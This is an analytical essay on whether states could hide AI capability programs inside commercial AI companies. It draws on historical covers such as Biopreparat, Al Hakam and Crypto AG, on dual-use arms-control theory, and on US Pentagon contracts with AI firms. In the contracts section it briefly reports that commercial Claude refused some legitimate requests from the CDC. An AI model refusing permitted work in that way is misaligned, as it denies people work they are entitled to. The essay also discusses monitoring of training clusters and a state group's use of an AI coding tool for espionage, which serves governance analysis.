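# Could Governments Run AI Capability Programs Inside Commercial AI Companies?

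## What a state program inside a company would be, and how civilian cover worked before

Governments have often placed secret weapons and intelligence work inside institutions that look civilian, including drug institutes, an animal-feed plant and a mining ship. Commercial AI companies could be used the same way. A small number of them, most American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems and sell to the public, other businesses and governments, including armed forces and intelligence agencies. A government that wanted an AI capability nobody sells might try to have it built inside one of these companies, because they already have the chips and engineers.

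A capability program is an organized state effort to develop AI abilities that the state could not buy as a finished product. It is a hosted program if a commercial company's staff, models or computers carry it out. Civilian cover is a real or pretended civilian activity that explains away the visible signs of a secret program. A capability program must involve development, so secrecy alone is not enough. A ministry that buys a translation tool does not have a capability program, however sensitive the documents it translates. An agency does have one if it pays engineers to train a model on intercepted naval radio traffic for a task no other customer could order. Whether adapting an existing model counts is a matter of judgment, since companies also tailor models for banks and hospitals.

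### Four arrangements

Governments and AI companies can deal with each other in four main ways, which differ in how much the two sides conceal.

The most open arrangement is an ordinary purchase. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, made a public agreement with OpenAI to let federal agencies use the business version of ChatGPT for one dollar per agency for a year.

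The next kind is acknowledged classified work, whose existence is public but whose content is secret. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that it had built a set of models called Claude Gov for American national security agencies, and that only people working in classified environments could use them. Outsiders know that the models exist and their broad purpose, but not the specific tasks, so they cannot tell whether the work only adapts a commercial product or amounts to a capability program.

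In an unacknowledged project at a willing company, the government and the company both keep the contract's existence secret. For example, an intelligence agency might pay an AI company to train a model that finds flaws in one foreign country's telephone exchanges. Only the chief executive and forty engineers would know. The company would publish nothing about the work, so it would not need to make false statements about it.

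The most concealed arrangement is a program hidden behind a company's ordinary civilian business. Suppose a company announces a large data center to train its next coding assistant. It does train the assistant, but for ten weeks of the year a fifth of the chips train a model for breaking into foreign networks. Anyone who asks about the electricity, the chip orders or the new staff gets a true commercial answer. This is an undeclared use, meaning a secret workload in a publicly known data center.

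These differences affect what evidence can prove. A published defense contract proves that a government buys from a company, and a leaked secret contract would prove that it pays for hidden development. Neither would prove that the company's products serve as cover. They are cover only if the commercial activity explains away something an observer would otherwise find suspicious.

### What building frontier AI takes

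Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models by having computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on examples and practice tasks. Training requires chips, power, data and researchers.

A large training run links tens of thousands of specialized chips or more for weeks or months. Companies own a mix of chip models and generations, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a hundred thousand of them draw up to 70 megawatts, before cooling and networking. That is more than 50,000 American homes use on average. Computing on this scale needs substations and large buildings.

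Data leaves far less of a trace. Developers train models on text, code, images and recordings, and on problems written for training by people or other models. A state can add material no company holds, such as intercepted messages or the results of weapons tests. Researchers are in one respect the scarcest input, because much of the know-how behind a successful large training run is unpublished, and the people who have it can usually work where they like. A secret program has to recruit them or borrow them from their employer.

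How much of this a hosted program would need depends on whether it trains a frontier model from scratch or adapts a finished one. Training from scratch takes a large share of a very large cluster. A finished model is a file, and a team with a copy can adapt it to a special task with a small fraction of the original computing, some unusual data and a few good engineers. Civilian cover would be most useful to a state training from scratch, because a team adapting a finished model might need little more than a locked room to work in.

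### Four covers and how they ended

Biopreparat and Al Hakam, two of the best-documented covers, were state organizations that posed as civilian. Two others, the Glomar Explorer and Crypto AG, relied on private business. The cases can be compared by who knew, what the civilian activity explained away, how long the cover held and what broke it.

Biopreparat was by far the largest of these programs. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning germ weapons, in 1972. In 1973 and 1974 its leadership created and funded Biopreparat to develop and produce such weapons behind legal biotechnology and drug research. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees at the organization's height, though other estimates of its staff run from 30,000 to 40,000. According to CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat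 scientists worked under the code name Ferment to engineer disease strains that had never existed in nature. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site, but that was enough for cover because vaccine makers also need fermenters, microbiologists and sealed laboratories.

Many people knew about the program, including numerous scientists and technicians whose clearances marked them as part of biological weapons work. Davis describes the state as guarding this work more closely than its nuclear work. The cover nonetheless lasted about fifteen years. It survived an anthrax release at Sverdlovsk in 1979, partly because Western governments had closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after the United States gave up its own germ weapons. It failed when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989. A British and American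 team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior deputy director, defected in 1992. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas as saying that outsiders still cannot enter the most important facilities.

Iraq's program was tiny by comparison. UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a history by the second United Nations inspection body for Iraq, puts its probable cost at tens of millions of dollars and ranks it as the most covert of the country's unconventional weapons programs. Iraqi officials chose the site for its main factory, Al Hakam, in March 1988 and equipped it largely with civilian equipment: nine large fermenters from a veterinary laboratory, and a smaller line from a plant built to make single-cell protein. According to the United Nations' *Note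 by the Secretary-General* (1995), which relies on Iraq's own later declarations, Al Hakam produced about 6,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 liters of anthrax in 1990.

At first, secrecy alone protected the Al Hakam plant. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 had not identified the plant and so did not bomb it (United Nations, 2005). Civilian cover came after the war, when Iraq had to accept inspectors from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). The Middle East Policy Council's *New Era Threat* recounts that Iraqi officials told the inspectors the plant produced protein for chicken feed and a bacterial insecticide for crops. Some inspectors accepted this explanation. One internal report from 1994 concluded that the site could not be used to make biological weapons, which infuriated others on the same team, according to a former UNSCOM official whose account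 appears in CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare.

The cover story first weakened in autumn 1994, when UNSCOM tried to add up all the equipment and growth media (the nutrients in which bacteria multiply) that Iraq had acquired. The British Iraq Inquiry records that this strengthened suspicion of Al Hakam. The quantities suggested industrial-scale production. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* reports that design features of the equipment also contradicted the animal-feed explanation. On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted having made germ agents at the plant but denied putting them into weapons. General Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs for long periods, left for Jordan on August 7. Ten days later, Iraq acknowledged filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with the agents.

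The order of events suggests that Iraq made its first admission because of accounting, backed by sanctions it badly wanted lifted, and the rest because of the defection. UNSCOM gave the defection great weight. Its account (United Nations, 1999) divides the whole disarmament effort into the periods before and after Kamel left. It is unclear how many Iraqis knew the secret, which lasted seven years, the last four under inspection. Officials claimed that Kamel had hidden information even from the deputy prime minister, but blaming him was convenient because he had just fled.

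The Hughes Glomar Explorer is the clearest example of a company's business used fully as cover. In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying three nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, and the CIA decided to lift the 1,750-ton wreck from a depth of more than three miles. The ship this required could not be hidden, so the agency needed a cover story for it. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* describes how the billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to pose as the owner of a vessel for mining manganese nodules, lumps of ore that lie on the seabed. A memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, quoted in Gizmodo's *That Time the CIA and Howard Hughes Tried to Steal a Soviet*, justified the choice on the grounds that deep-ocean mining was an infant industry that might be very profitable. Because the industry was so new, few people knew what a normal mining ship looked like. Workers hid the giant lifting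 claw by assembling it inside a covered barge.

The CIA's director restricted knowledge of the project to a security compartment called Jennifer, which was open to a small group in the White House and the intelligence agencies. Cleared contractors joined the engineering work. *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010) draws this account from the CIA's declassified history. Two Soviet naval vessels watched the ship for almost fourteen days in the summer of 1974 without stopping the recovery, which brought up part of the submarine. The cover lasted a little over three years from the start of construction in November 1971. It ended because burglars took papers from Hughes's Summa Corporation in June 1974. One of the papers connected Hughes to the CIA, and the police search for it set off rumors among journalists. The CIA's director persuaded those who had the story to hold it for a while,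 but the *Los Angeles Times* printed a first version in February 1975 and the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the rest in March. The White House then canceled a second recovery attempt.

Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, lasted far longer as a cover. Over dinner in Washington in 1951, its founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. At that stage he still owned the company and was a willing participant in an unacknowledged project. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, bought the firm for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership behind a Liechtenstein law firm. They then sold rigged machines to much of the world and secure ones to friendly governments. A Washington Post investigation, which the Daily Herald ran as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*,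 reconstructed these dealings from internal CIA and BND histories. More than 120 countries bought from the company over the decades, though the Soviet Union and China did not because they suspected its Western ties.

Crypto AG was a real and profitable business. By the mid-1970s it employed more than 250 people, and only one member of its board knew who owned it. Its engineers and salespeople traveled the world with equipment they believed to be secure. According to Dover and Aldrich's *Cryptography and the Global South*, only the secretary within the US State Department was cleared to know how the operation worked. The Swiss foreign intelligence service learned the truth in autumn 1993 and kept it from every defense minister until 2019, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel) found in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). Federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995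 and gave up without establishing who owned it. Inside the intelligence service, successive chiefs and no more than two other employees knew, according to an English-language account, *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020).

The operation continued for decades despite repeated leaks. Dover and Aldrich list a 1977 biography of the American codebreaker who had made the original deal, a book on the US National Security Agency in the early 1980s, and Swiss and American press reports in 1994 and 1995. The press reports followed Iran's arrest of the Crypto salesman Hans Bühler, who knew nothing of the rigging. The company denied everything. An intelligence historian cited in DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* thinks the arrest helped persuade the Germans to withdraw in 1993, but the CIA carried on alone until it sold the firm's assets in 2018.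 Journalists published the full story in February 2020, fifty years after the purchase, when the operation had already ended.

### What the covers had in common

All four had a plausible civilian purpose, but it served a different function in each. Mining was the explanation for a ship too large to hide, and making chicken feed was the explanation for a hall of fermenters. At Crypto AG nothing looked suspicious, and the commercial purpose served to make customers trust the product.

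These explanations were hard to refute because civilian and military work used the same equipment. A veterinary laboratory's fermenters would look no different if they were growing anthrax, so an inspector learned little by examining them. Arms control scholars use "distinguishability" to mean how easily military use can be told from civilian use, and "integration" to mean how deeply a technology is embedded in both the military and civilian economies. An AI company's chips are also hard to distinguish by use, since the same chips can train a coding assistant or a model for attacking networks.

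Few people knew the secret in the two company cases and apparently in Iraq. Biopreparat, the exception, kept its secret for fifteen years with thousands of knowing participants because the Soviet state controlled where they worked, what they published and whether they traveled. A company in an open society cannot control its staff that way. Crypto AG did not need such control because a few specialists could weaken a cipher that everyone else then built and sold in good faith. It is far less certain that a large training run could be divided up as neatly, since many engineers normally watch over it.

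Inspection was weak or absent nearly everywhere. The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectors, Soviet sailors could watch the Glomar Explorer but had no right to board it, and Liechtenstein law blocked the Swiss police. Iraq after 1991 was an exception. In roughly six months of 1995, UNSCOM's monitors inspected Al Hakam more than twenty times, and cameras ran there between visits. Even so, the most telling evidence came from comparing what Iraq had imported with what its declared activities could have used.

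The historical record contains only covers that failed or outlived their usefulness, so it cannot establish how often cover succeeds. If states had run twenty such programs and sixteen were never discovered, historians would know of four, just as they would if there had only ever been four. The durations of the known cases also probably understate how long a good cover lasts.

Chance also affects which covers become known. Dover and Aldrich attribute the exposure of Crypto AG to the number of countries involved and to retired officers who were proud of the operation and wanted a written history of it. An operation run by one state, with no such history, would have left much less evidence. The affair also exposed a second Swiss firm, Omnisec, which had sold weakened devices to Swiss federal agencies. Swiss officials discovered the problem between 2002 and 2008, but the public didn't learn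 the company's name until November 2020, two years after it dissolved.

The usual list of cases also omits innocent sites, which misleads in the opposite direction by making suspicious equipment look more damning than it is. Iraq is a rare case in which such sites were counted. In 1995, according to the United Nations, UNSCOM was monitoring 79 sites with some biological capability. Five had played a significant part in the weapons program, as far as the inspectors then knew. Thirteen were breweries, distilleries and dairies. A fermenter was therefore only modest evidence of a program, because it was not much more likely to be present where a program existed than where none did.

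## Why AI is hard to sort into civilian and military

Anyone looking for a secret program inside an AI company has to separate military work from civilian work that may look just like it. This is much harder for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) set out to measure this variation to explain why states have agreed on limits for some weapons but failed to agree on limits for others.

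### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe use four criteria to judge distinguishability, or how easily military use can be told from civilian use: physical appearance, how much of the development process military and civilian versions share, how users deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Warships are easy to distinguish because they carry large guns and heavy armor that merchant ships don't need. When the two uses are harder to tell apart, a state needs more monitoring before it can trust what it sees, such as sending an inspector into a factory when satellite photographs don't show what it makes.

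Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The more integrated the technology, the more an inspector would learn beyond what they came to check. An inspector at a uranium plant learns little about the host country's tanks or car industry, but one at a drone factory might learn the design of a valuable commercial power system and get a fair idea of how many military drones the country could build in a war.

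Inspections must therefore be intrusive when distinguishability is low, but states are unwilling to allow such inspections when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. They split technologies whose properties changed over time into separate periods, which gave them 29 cases.

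Sixteen of the cases, including aircraft, artillery and warships, were in wide use but easy to tell from their civilian counterparts. States limited many of these and checked compliance through their own intelligence or tightly restricted inspections. Six had few uses, but their military and civilian versions were hard to tell apart. In the best-known of these, nuclear technology, most states accepted inspectors in their civilian plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Long-range rockets after 1970 and the first generation of satellites had few uses and were easy to tell from their civilian counterparts, and states signed treaties on both. The other five cases are in the dead zone, where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian versions are hard to distinguish: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since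 1970. Only biotechnology produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union broke it through its Biopreparat program.

A technology's civilian and military uses can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known open pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the first limits on long-range missiles followed. Spacecraft became harder to classify once they could dock with satellites to repair them, because the same craft could also disable satellites.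 Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

The evidence has limits. Vaynman and Volpe did the scoring themselves, on a two-level scale, and their claim about the dead zone rests on only five cases. They also wrote about treaties, whereas hiding a program inside a company involves deception. But an observer who cannot tell two uses apart is also easy to deceive, and one of their examples involves a private firm. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to check some 7,000 German factories for forbidden arms production, and Rheinmetall made artillery under the guise of railway development.

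Vaynman and Volpe left AI out of their 24 technologies because they counted only things that can serve as a weapon or carry one. When they quickly scored technologies they had left out, they rated semiconductors and high-performance computers low on distinguishability and high on integration, and they expect AI to score the same way. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses their reasoning to conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but it treats a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a separate case. This is sensible because a particular project may be much easier to recognize than the technology as a whole.

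### An enrichment plant, a fermenter and a training cluster

A uranium enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the form of the metal that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, but the same plant can keep enriching uranium until it is fit for a bomb. Inspectors can therefore learn little about the owner's purpose from the building and its machines, but much more from the uranium, because they can measure how enriched it is. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the White House that monitoring a centrifuge plant would require continuous access at the perimeter of the buildings, and measurements of the electricity and uranium going in and the product and waste coming out. Centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium also scatter distinctive particles that instruments can detect from some distance. *Nuclear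 Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious equivalent for AI.

A fermenter's purpose is harder to determine. Even a sample of its contents may not reveal it, because doctors and public health laboratories also work with dangerous organisms. Biological weapons have few military uses, but the civilian industry that uses the same equipment has grown enormously since genetic engineering began in the 1970s. Biotechnology companies opposed inspections under the treaty to protect their trade secrets.

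*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places a cluster of AI chips between a missile silo and a fermenter. Like a silo, the cluster is conspicuous, and its chips come from a few suppliers. But like a fermenter, the same cluster may serve many purposes, including permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

Civilian and military users can share a single training run as well as equipment. Suppose a developer trains a model on public text, computer code and practice problems, producing one file of weights. A bank may later use a copy to review contracts, and an intelligence agency may use another copy to sort intercepted messages. An inspector with complete records of the training run could not tell whether it was civilian or military, because that depends on how the model is used after training.

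| | Enrichment plant | Fermenter | AI training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider can see | Buildings, power supply, sometimes particles | Very little | Buildings, power supply, cooling, chip purchases |
| What would point to military use | Uranium enriched far beyond reactor fuel | The organism and the quantity | Unusual data or tasks, or nothing at all if the model is general |
| Distinguishability | Low | Low | Low |
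| Integration | Low in both sectors | Low military, high civilian | High in both sectors |

The scores for the enrichment plant and the fermenter are the ones Vaynman and Volpe gave nuclear technology and modern biotechnology, and the cluster's scores follow their expectation for AI. All three technologies score low on distinguishability, which hides the most important difference between them. Enrichment has a physical threshold that peaceful users rarely need to cross, while general-purpose AI training has no such threshold.

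*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) offers a finer scale for foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, rates algorithms as very low on distinguishability, training data as low, computing power as low to medium, software as medium and military hardware as high. These ratings are one writer's judgments, but the order is plausible. Civilian and military uses become easier to tell apart as a model gets closer to being part of a weapon, and development comes early in that sequence, when an observer has the least evidence to distinguish them.

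High integration also complicates inspection. Daley points out that a monitor checking a cluster could learn how quickly a state can mobilize computing power, which facilities support national security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process. An analyst who combined even summary records with hiring and electricity data might infer the timing of a company's experiments. A company with no secret program would still have good reasons to turn an inspector away, so a refusal is weak evidence that a program exists.

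### Would a state need a cover?

The historical covers all explained something or reassured someone. A state may not need a cover while an AI model is being developed. It needs one when its secret work looks different from civilian work, but general capability is what AI companies sell, and producing it takes the same chips, electricity and engineers whoever ends up using it. The state may still need to keep its use of the model secret.

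A secret program needs cover when its work looks different from the civilian activity that would have taken place without it. Al Hakam's fermenters looked exactly like civilian ones, but Iraq had no animal-feed business that required such a plant, so officials had to invent one as a cover story. An AI company would build its data centers in any case, because it has customers for them.

To a foreign analyst looking at satellite pictures, a real business that conceals a military purpose looks the same as a cover company. But the state does not have to invent an industry, as the CIA did with seabed mining, or tell a lie that an investigator might later catch. Military work on a company's ordinary chips also needs no hidden site, which avoids a problem that nuclear programs have faced. Vaynman and Volpe observe that states which moved weapons work to hidden sites made it easier to tell from peaceful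 work, because a peaceful program had no reason to hide.

The claim that general capability is the product has strong support. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes the line between specialized and general models as increasingly blurred, because general systems are taking over specialized functions. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) recounts two disclosures by Anthropic that show how far this has gone in hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming tool, to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously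 unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser.

The Chinese group did not need a laboratory or a computing cluster, and it had no agreement with Anthropic. It secretly used a product that Anthropic had developed openly. Mythos Preview came out of a private company's own research, yet few governments could have matched what it did on their own. Neither case involved a hosted program, since no state organized the development. Both suggest that a government can now get abilities from the market that would once have required a secret program.

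A capability program, by definition, aims at something the state could not buy as a finished product. If general models are for sale, most states would not have to hide the largest and most visible part of the work, which is training a frontier model from scratch. They would still have to hide the specialized work that no other customer wants, and the argument needs more care when applied to that work.

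### Specialized work

Models trained on classified data differ from commercial models in their training data. In Hickey's example, developers adapt a general image-recognition model with satellite and sensor data until it can detect an adversary's missiles on the move. Hickey argues that an inspector would learn more about the developer from the data used for this adaptation than from the vast general collection used for the original training. This suggests that military and civilian development are not the same, but it does little to help an outside observer distinguish them, because a dataset has no visible size or shape and adapting a finished model takes relatively little computing.

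Outsiders might see the precautions around the data, such as separate computers and vetted staff. A company can truthfully explain these by pointing to acknowledged classified work, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov models. It doesn't need a civilian cover story, as Iraq did when it used chicken feed production to hide its biological weapons work at Al Hakam.

A state would have the most reason to use a cover if it had a company train a very large model from scratch on secret material. The company would have to set aside a large block of chips behind security barriers for weeks or months, and it could not sell the result. Investors and engineers might ask why the next product was late. Without a cover, the state would have to admit that a large classified project existed. Programs of this kind are also the most expensive and probably the rarest.

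Offensive cyber work is hard to classify as purely military because it closely resembles an ordinary commercial service. Companies hire specialists to break into their own networks and find the weak points, a market worth between one and two billion dollars in 2021. These specialists use many of the same tools as attackers, such as Nmap, a freely available program that scans networks. A model that is good at finding flaws therefore has customers in banking and aerospace as well as in intelligence agencies. Vaynman and Volpe scored cyber weapons low on distinguishability and high on integration in both the civilian and military sectors.

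Civilian and military work become easier to tell apart when developers train a model for a particular target. A commercial developer has good reason to get software flaws fixed, while an attacker wants them to stay open. A model trained on a replica of one country's telephone exchanges, and rewarded for staying unnoticed for months, would be hard to explain as a security product. Engineers working on it would probably realize this, but outsiders would see a software company doing security research.

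The argument fails most clearly for weapons themselves. Hickey recounts that Vladimir Putin supported an American plan in 2009 to deploy the Aegis missile-defense system in the Black Sea, because Aegis could do little against Russia's missiles and was meant to defend against Iran. Russia could infer that purpose from the hardware's limits. A model for steering armed drones likewise needs drones and places to test them, which a company selling chatbots would struggle to explain. A state would more naturally give that work to an arms manufacturer. Pruet and colleagues exclude narrow systems, such as those for late-phase targeting, from their account of general models.

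Most specialized work does differ from commercial development, but employees are best placed to notice the difference, so a cover story would have to convince them. Iraq's cover story was meant for foreign inspectors, and the mining story was meant for Soviet sailors and the press. An AI company working on a target-specific model might need a story for its own engineers, for instance that the replica telephone exchange belongs to a client who wants it tested. The closest precedent is Crypto AG, whose owners deceived most of its staff.

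### The case against nuclear analogies

Much of the writing on secret AI projects draws on the history of the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that a US congressional commission called in 2024 for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. Gibbons argues that such comparisons neglect differences in who controls the technology, what safety means, and how the work is organized.

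The difference in control between nuclear weapons and AI matters for hidden programs. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch. The head of an AI company can decide to release a model, but any harm comes later, through the people who use it. Gibbons quotes two other experts who say nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of a general capability. No weapons laboratory has sold its weapons to the public, so a government that wanted them had to build or steal them. Gibbons still uses the comparison to warn about giving single individuals so much responsibility.

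AI's origins also differ from those of nuclear weapons. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, argued that governments had already missed the chance to monopolize AI development. The Manhattan Project's secrecy depended on such a monopoly, whereas a government working with an AI company starts with methods and staff that are already in the commercial sector. The historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects to the nuclear comparison on other grounds, arguing that people choose it partly because they know the arms race ended without catastrophe.

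Dodge and Hochberg go further and call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. They write that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. They say Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, but it should still be judged on its merits, and it is right about the uses of a finished model. They go too far when they add that computing power, weights, engineers and electricity are all beyond inspection. A hundred thousand chips are hard to hide, unlike weights, which are easy to copy and conceal. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want the United States to deny chips to China, which works only if someone can find out where the chips are.

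Daley uses the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons only as a source of monitoring methods, and does not assume that AI will deter wars as nuclear weapons may have done. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each government chose its number by deciding how much doubt it could accept, not by technical measurement. Governments monitoring AI companies will have to make the same decision with less physical evidence.

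Given these objections, several parallels with AI fail: the telltale particles, the threshold between reactor fuel and bomb material, the government monopoly, and the finished weapon that exists apart from any civilian product. Two others still hold, because training requires large industrial sites and checking a site conflicts with protecting its secrets. Biopreparat and Al Hakam also remain largely sound comparisons, since the central problem in both cases was equipment with civilian and military uses. But AI is harder to sort than either. Finding anthrax in a fermenter at Al Hakam would have contradicted Iraq's account of the plant, whereas an inspector who found a powerful general model at an AI company would have found what the company says it makes.

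## Defense contracts and legal pressure in the United States

Most public information about American AI work on secret networks comes from contract notices, press statements and two lawsuits that Anthropic brought against the Defense Department. The lawsuits are the most useful source because they document how a commercial model gets onto a military network and how little its maker can see once it is there.

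### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

The process starts with a contract, either with the government or with a contractor that already runs software for it. Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, reached the government through existing contractors. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes a 2024 deal in which the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, ran the secure software and servers that Claude needed. For a direct contract, the Pentagon typically publishes the company's name, a maximum value and a few lines about the purpose. In June 2025, it announced a contract for OpenAI to develop prototype AI capabilities for warfighting and administration, and committed about $2 million of a possible $200 million. The full terms and the individual tasks usually stay private.

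The government approves the company and its product separately. Anthropic was vetted for 18 months for a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025, Claude gained approval for sensitive unclassified data, which the Pentagon handles at Impact Levels 4 and 5. Classified data requires Level 6, and Level 7 covers top secret material. Approvals at these levels are harder to follow from outside. The Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies in May 2026, but in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, DefenseScoop could not establish which already had full authorization.

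AI companies tune models for government users before delivering them. The commercial version of Claude refuses some requests that an agency has good reason to make, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found when using it in 2025. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, is meant to avoid such refusals. By January 2026, its usage policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic has not published what it trained Claude Gov on or how much the model's abilities differ from the commercial version's.

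Anthropic then hands over the finished model, and the government or its contractor installs it on servers cut off from the public internet. AWS or another cloud provider and the Pentagon test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic answers questions but does not run the tests. After installation, Anthropic cannot alter the model, shut it down or read what users type. Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the scoring cannot block anything. The government did not dispute this account in the district court.

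Companies differ in how much support they provide after that. OpenAI said that its staff with security clearances would work alongside government personnel and that its models would run only on cloud networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI did not say how many staff would be involved or what they would work on.

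A supplier in Anthropic's position could therefore truthfully say that it doesn't know what the military does with its model. Its engineers would know about unusual training they had done, but not about later use. A state that only wants to hide how it uses a finished model has very few company employees to worry about.

### The Pentagon's agreements

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contract was for two years. In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a chat service for unclassified work, with Google's Gemini as its first model. At that point Anthropic's Claude was the only model from the four companies in classified use.

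On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced wider agreements with seven companies (AWS, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection) and added Oracle a few hours later. All eight agreed to deploy their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use." Some build AI models, while others mainly supply chips or cloud computing. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some companies were still settling the details of their contracts, and that the Pentagon gave no start dates or prices.

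An outsider can learn very little about the purpose from the phrase "lawful operational use." Employees and the public can compare events with a usage policy that lists forbidden tasks, but if a clause allows anything lawful, its limits depend on how government lawyers interpret the law, which they may do in secret. OpenAI says that its contract excludes mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated systems that track behavior. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the weapons limit as "human responsibility for the use of force," which is close to existing Pentagon policy and weaker than the ban Anthropic wanted.

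By September 2026 some of the new models were in classified use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that soldiers were using ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on Maven, Palantir's system for analyzing battlefield data. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes an unnamed official who said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. GenAI.mil, an unclassified service, did not let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. One complaint about an unclassified service is weak evidence, but it suggests that the government was getting less from AI companies than the public was.

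The tuned versions are also partly public. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT Mil joined GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, for planning, policy, logistics and administration. A staff member might use it to fill out travel forms. A bank might order similar tailoring, so it is hard to call this a capability program.

A closer case is a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to develop swarms of autonomous drones that obey spoken commands. OpenAI joined a competing team, and SpaceX's xAI entered separately. OpenAI's models would turn the commands into digital instructions, according to a document that Bloomberg reviewed. The project fits the definition of a capability program because the Pentagon is paying for something nobody sells. But OpenAI's part appears to be an existing model doing a translation task, and the work's existence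 is public.

Reports about the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, describe it using AI models rather than developing them. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before announcing it in April 2026, and later gave government partners access. News reports that month said the NSA had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had just declared Anthropic a security risk. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" while insisting that Anthropic was still a risk. The court record confirms that government partners got access, but the evidence of the NSA's involvement comes from press reports.

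### Training on classified data

A model can work with secret documents without learning from them, through a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In German's example, an intelligence analyst asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a restricted library for relevant reports and passes the useful sections to a commercial model, which writes an answer. The model's weights don't change, and many such systems then delete the exchange. An analyst who works on Iraq cannot get answers about China because the library holds no documents about China.

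Training on the same documents would change the weights. The model might then connect facts across thousands of reports, but it might also repeat those facts to anyone who asked the right question. Intelligence agencies let each person see only the secrets their work requires, and a model trained on everything would bypass that restriction. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, gave the example of a user asking for the real names of an agency's informants.

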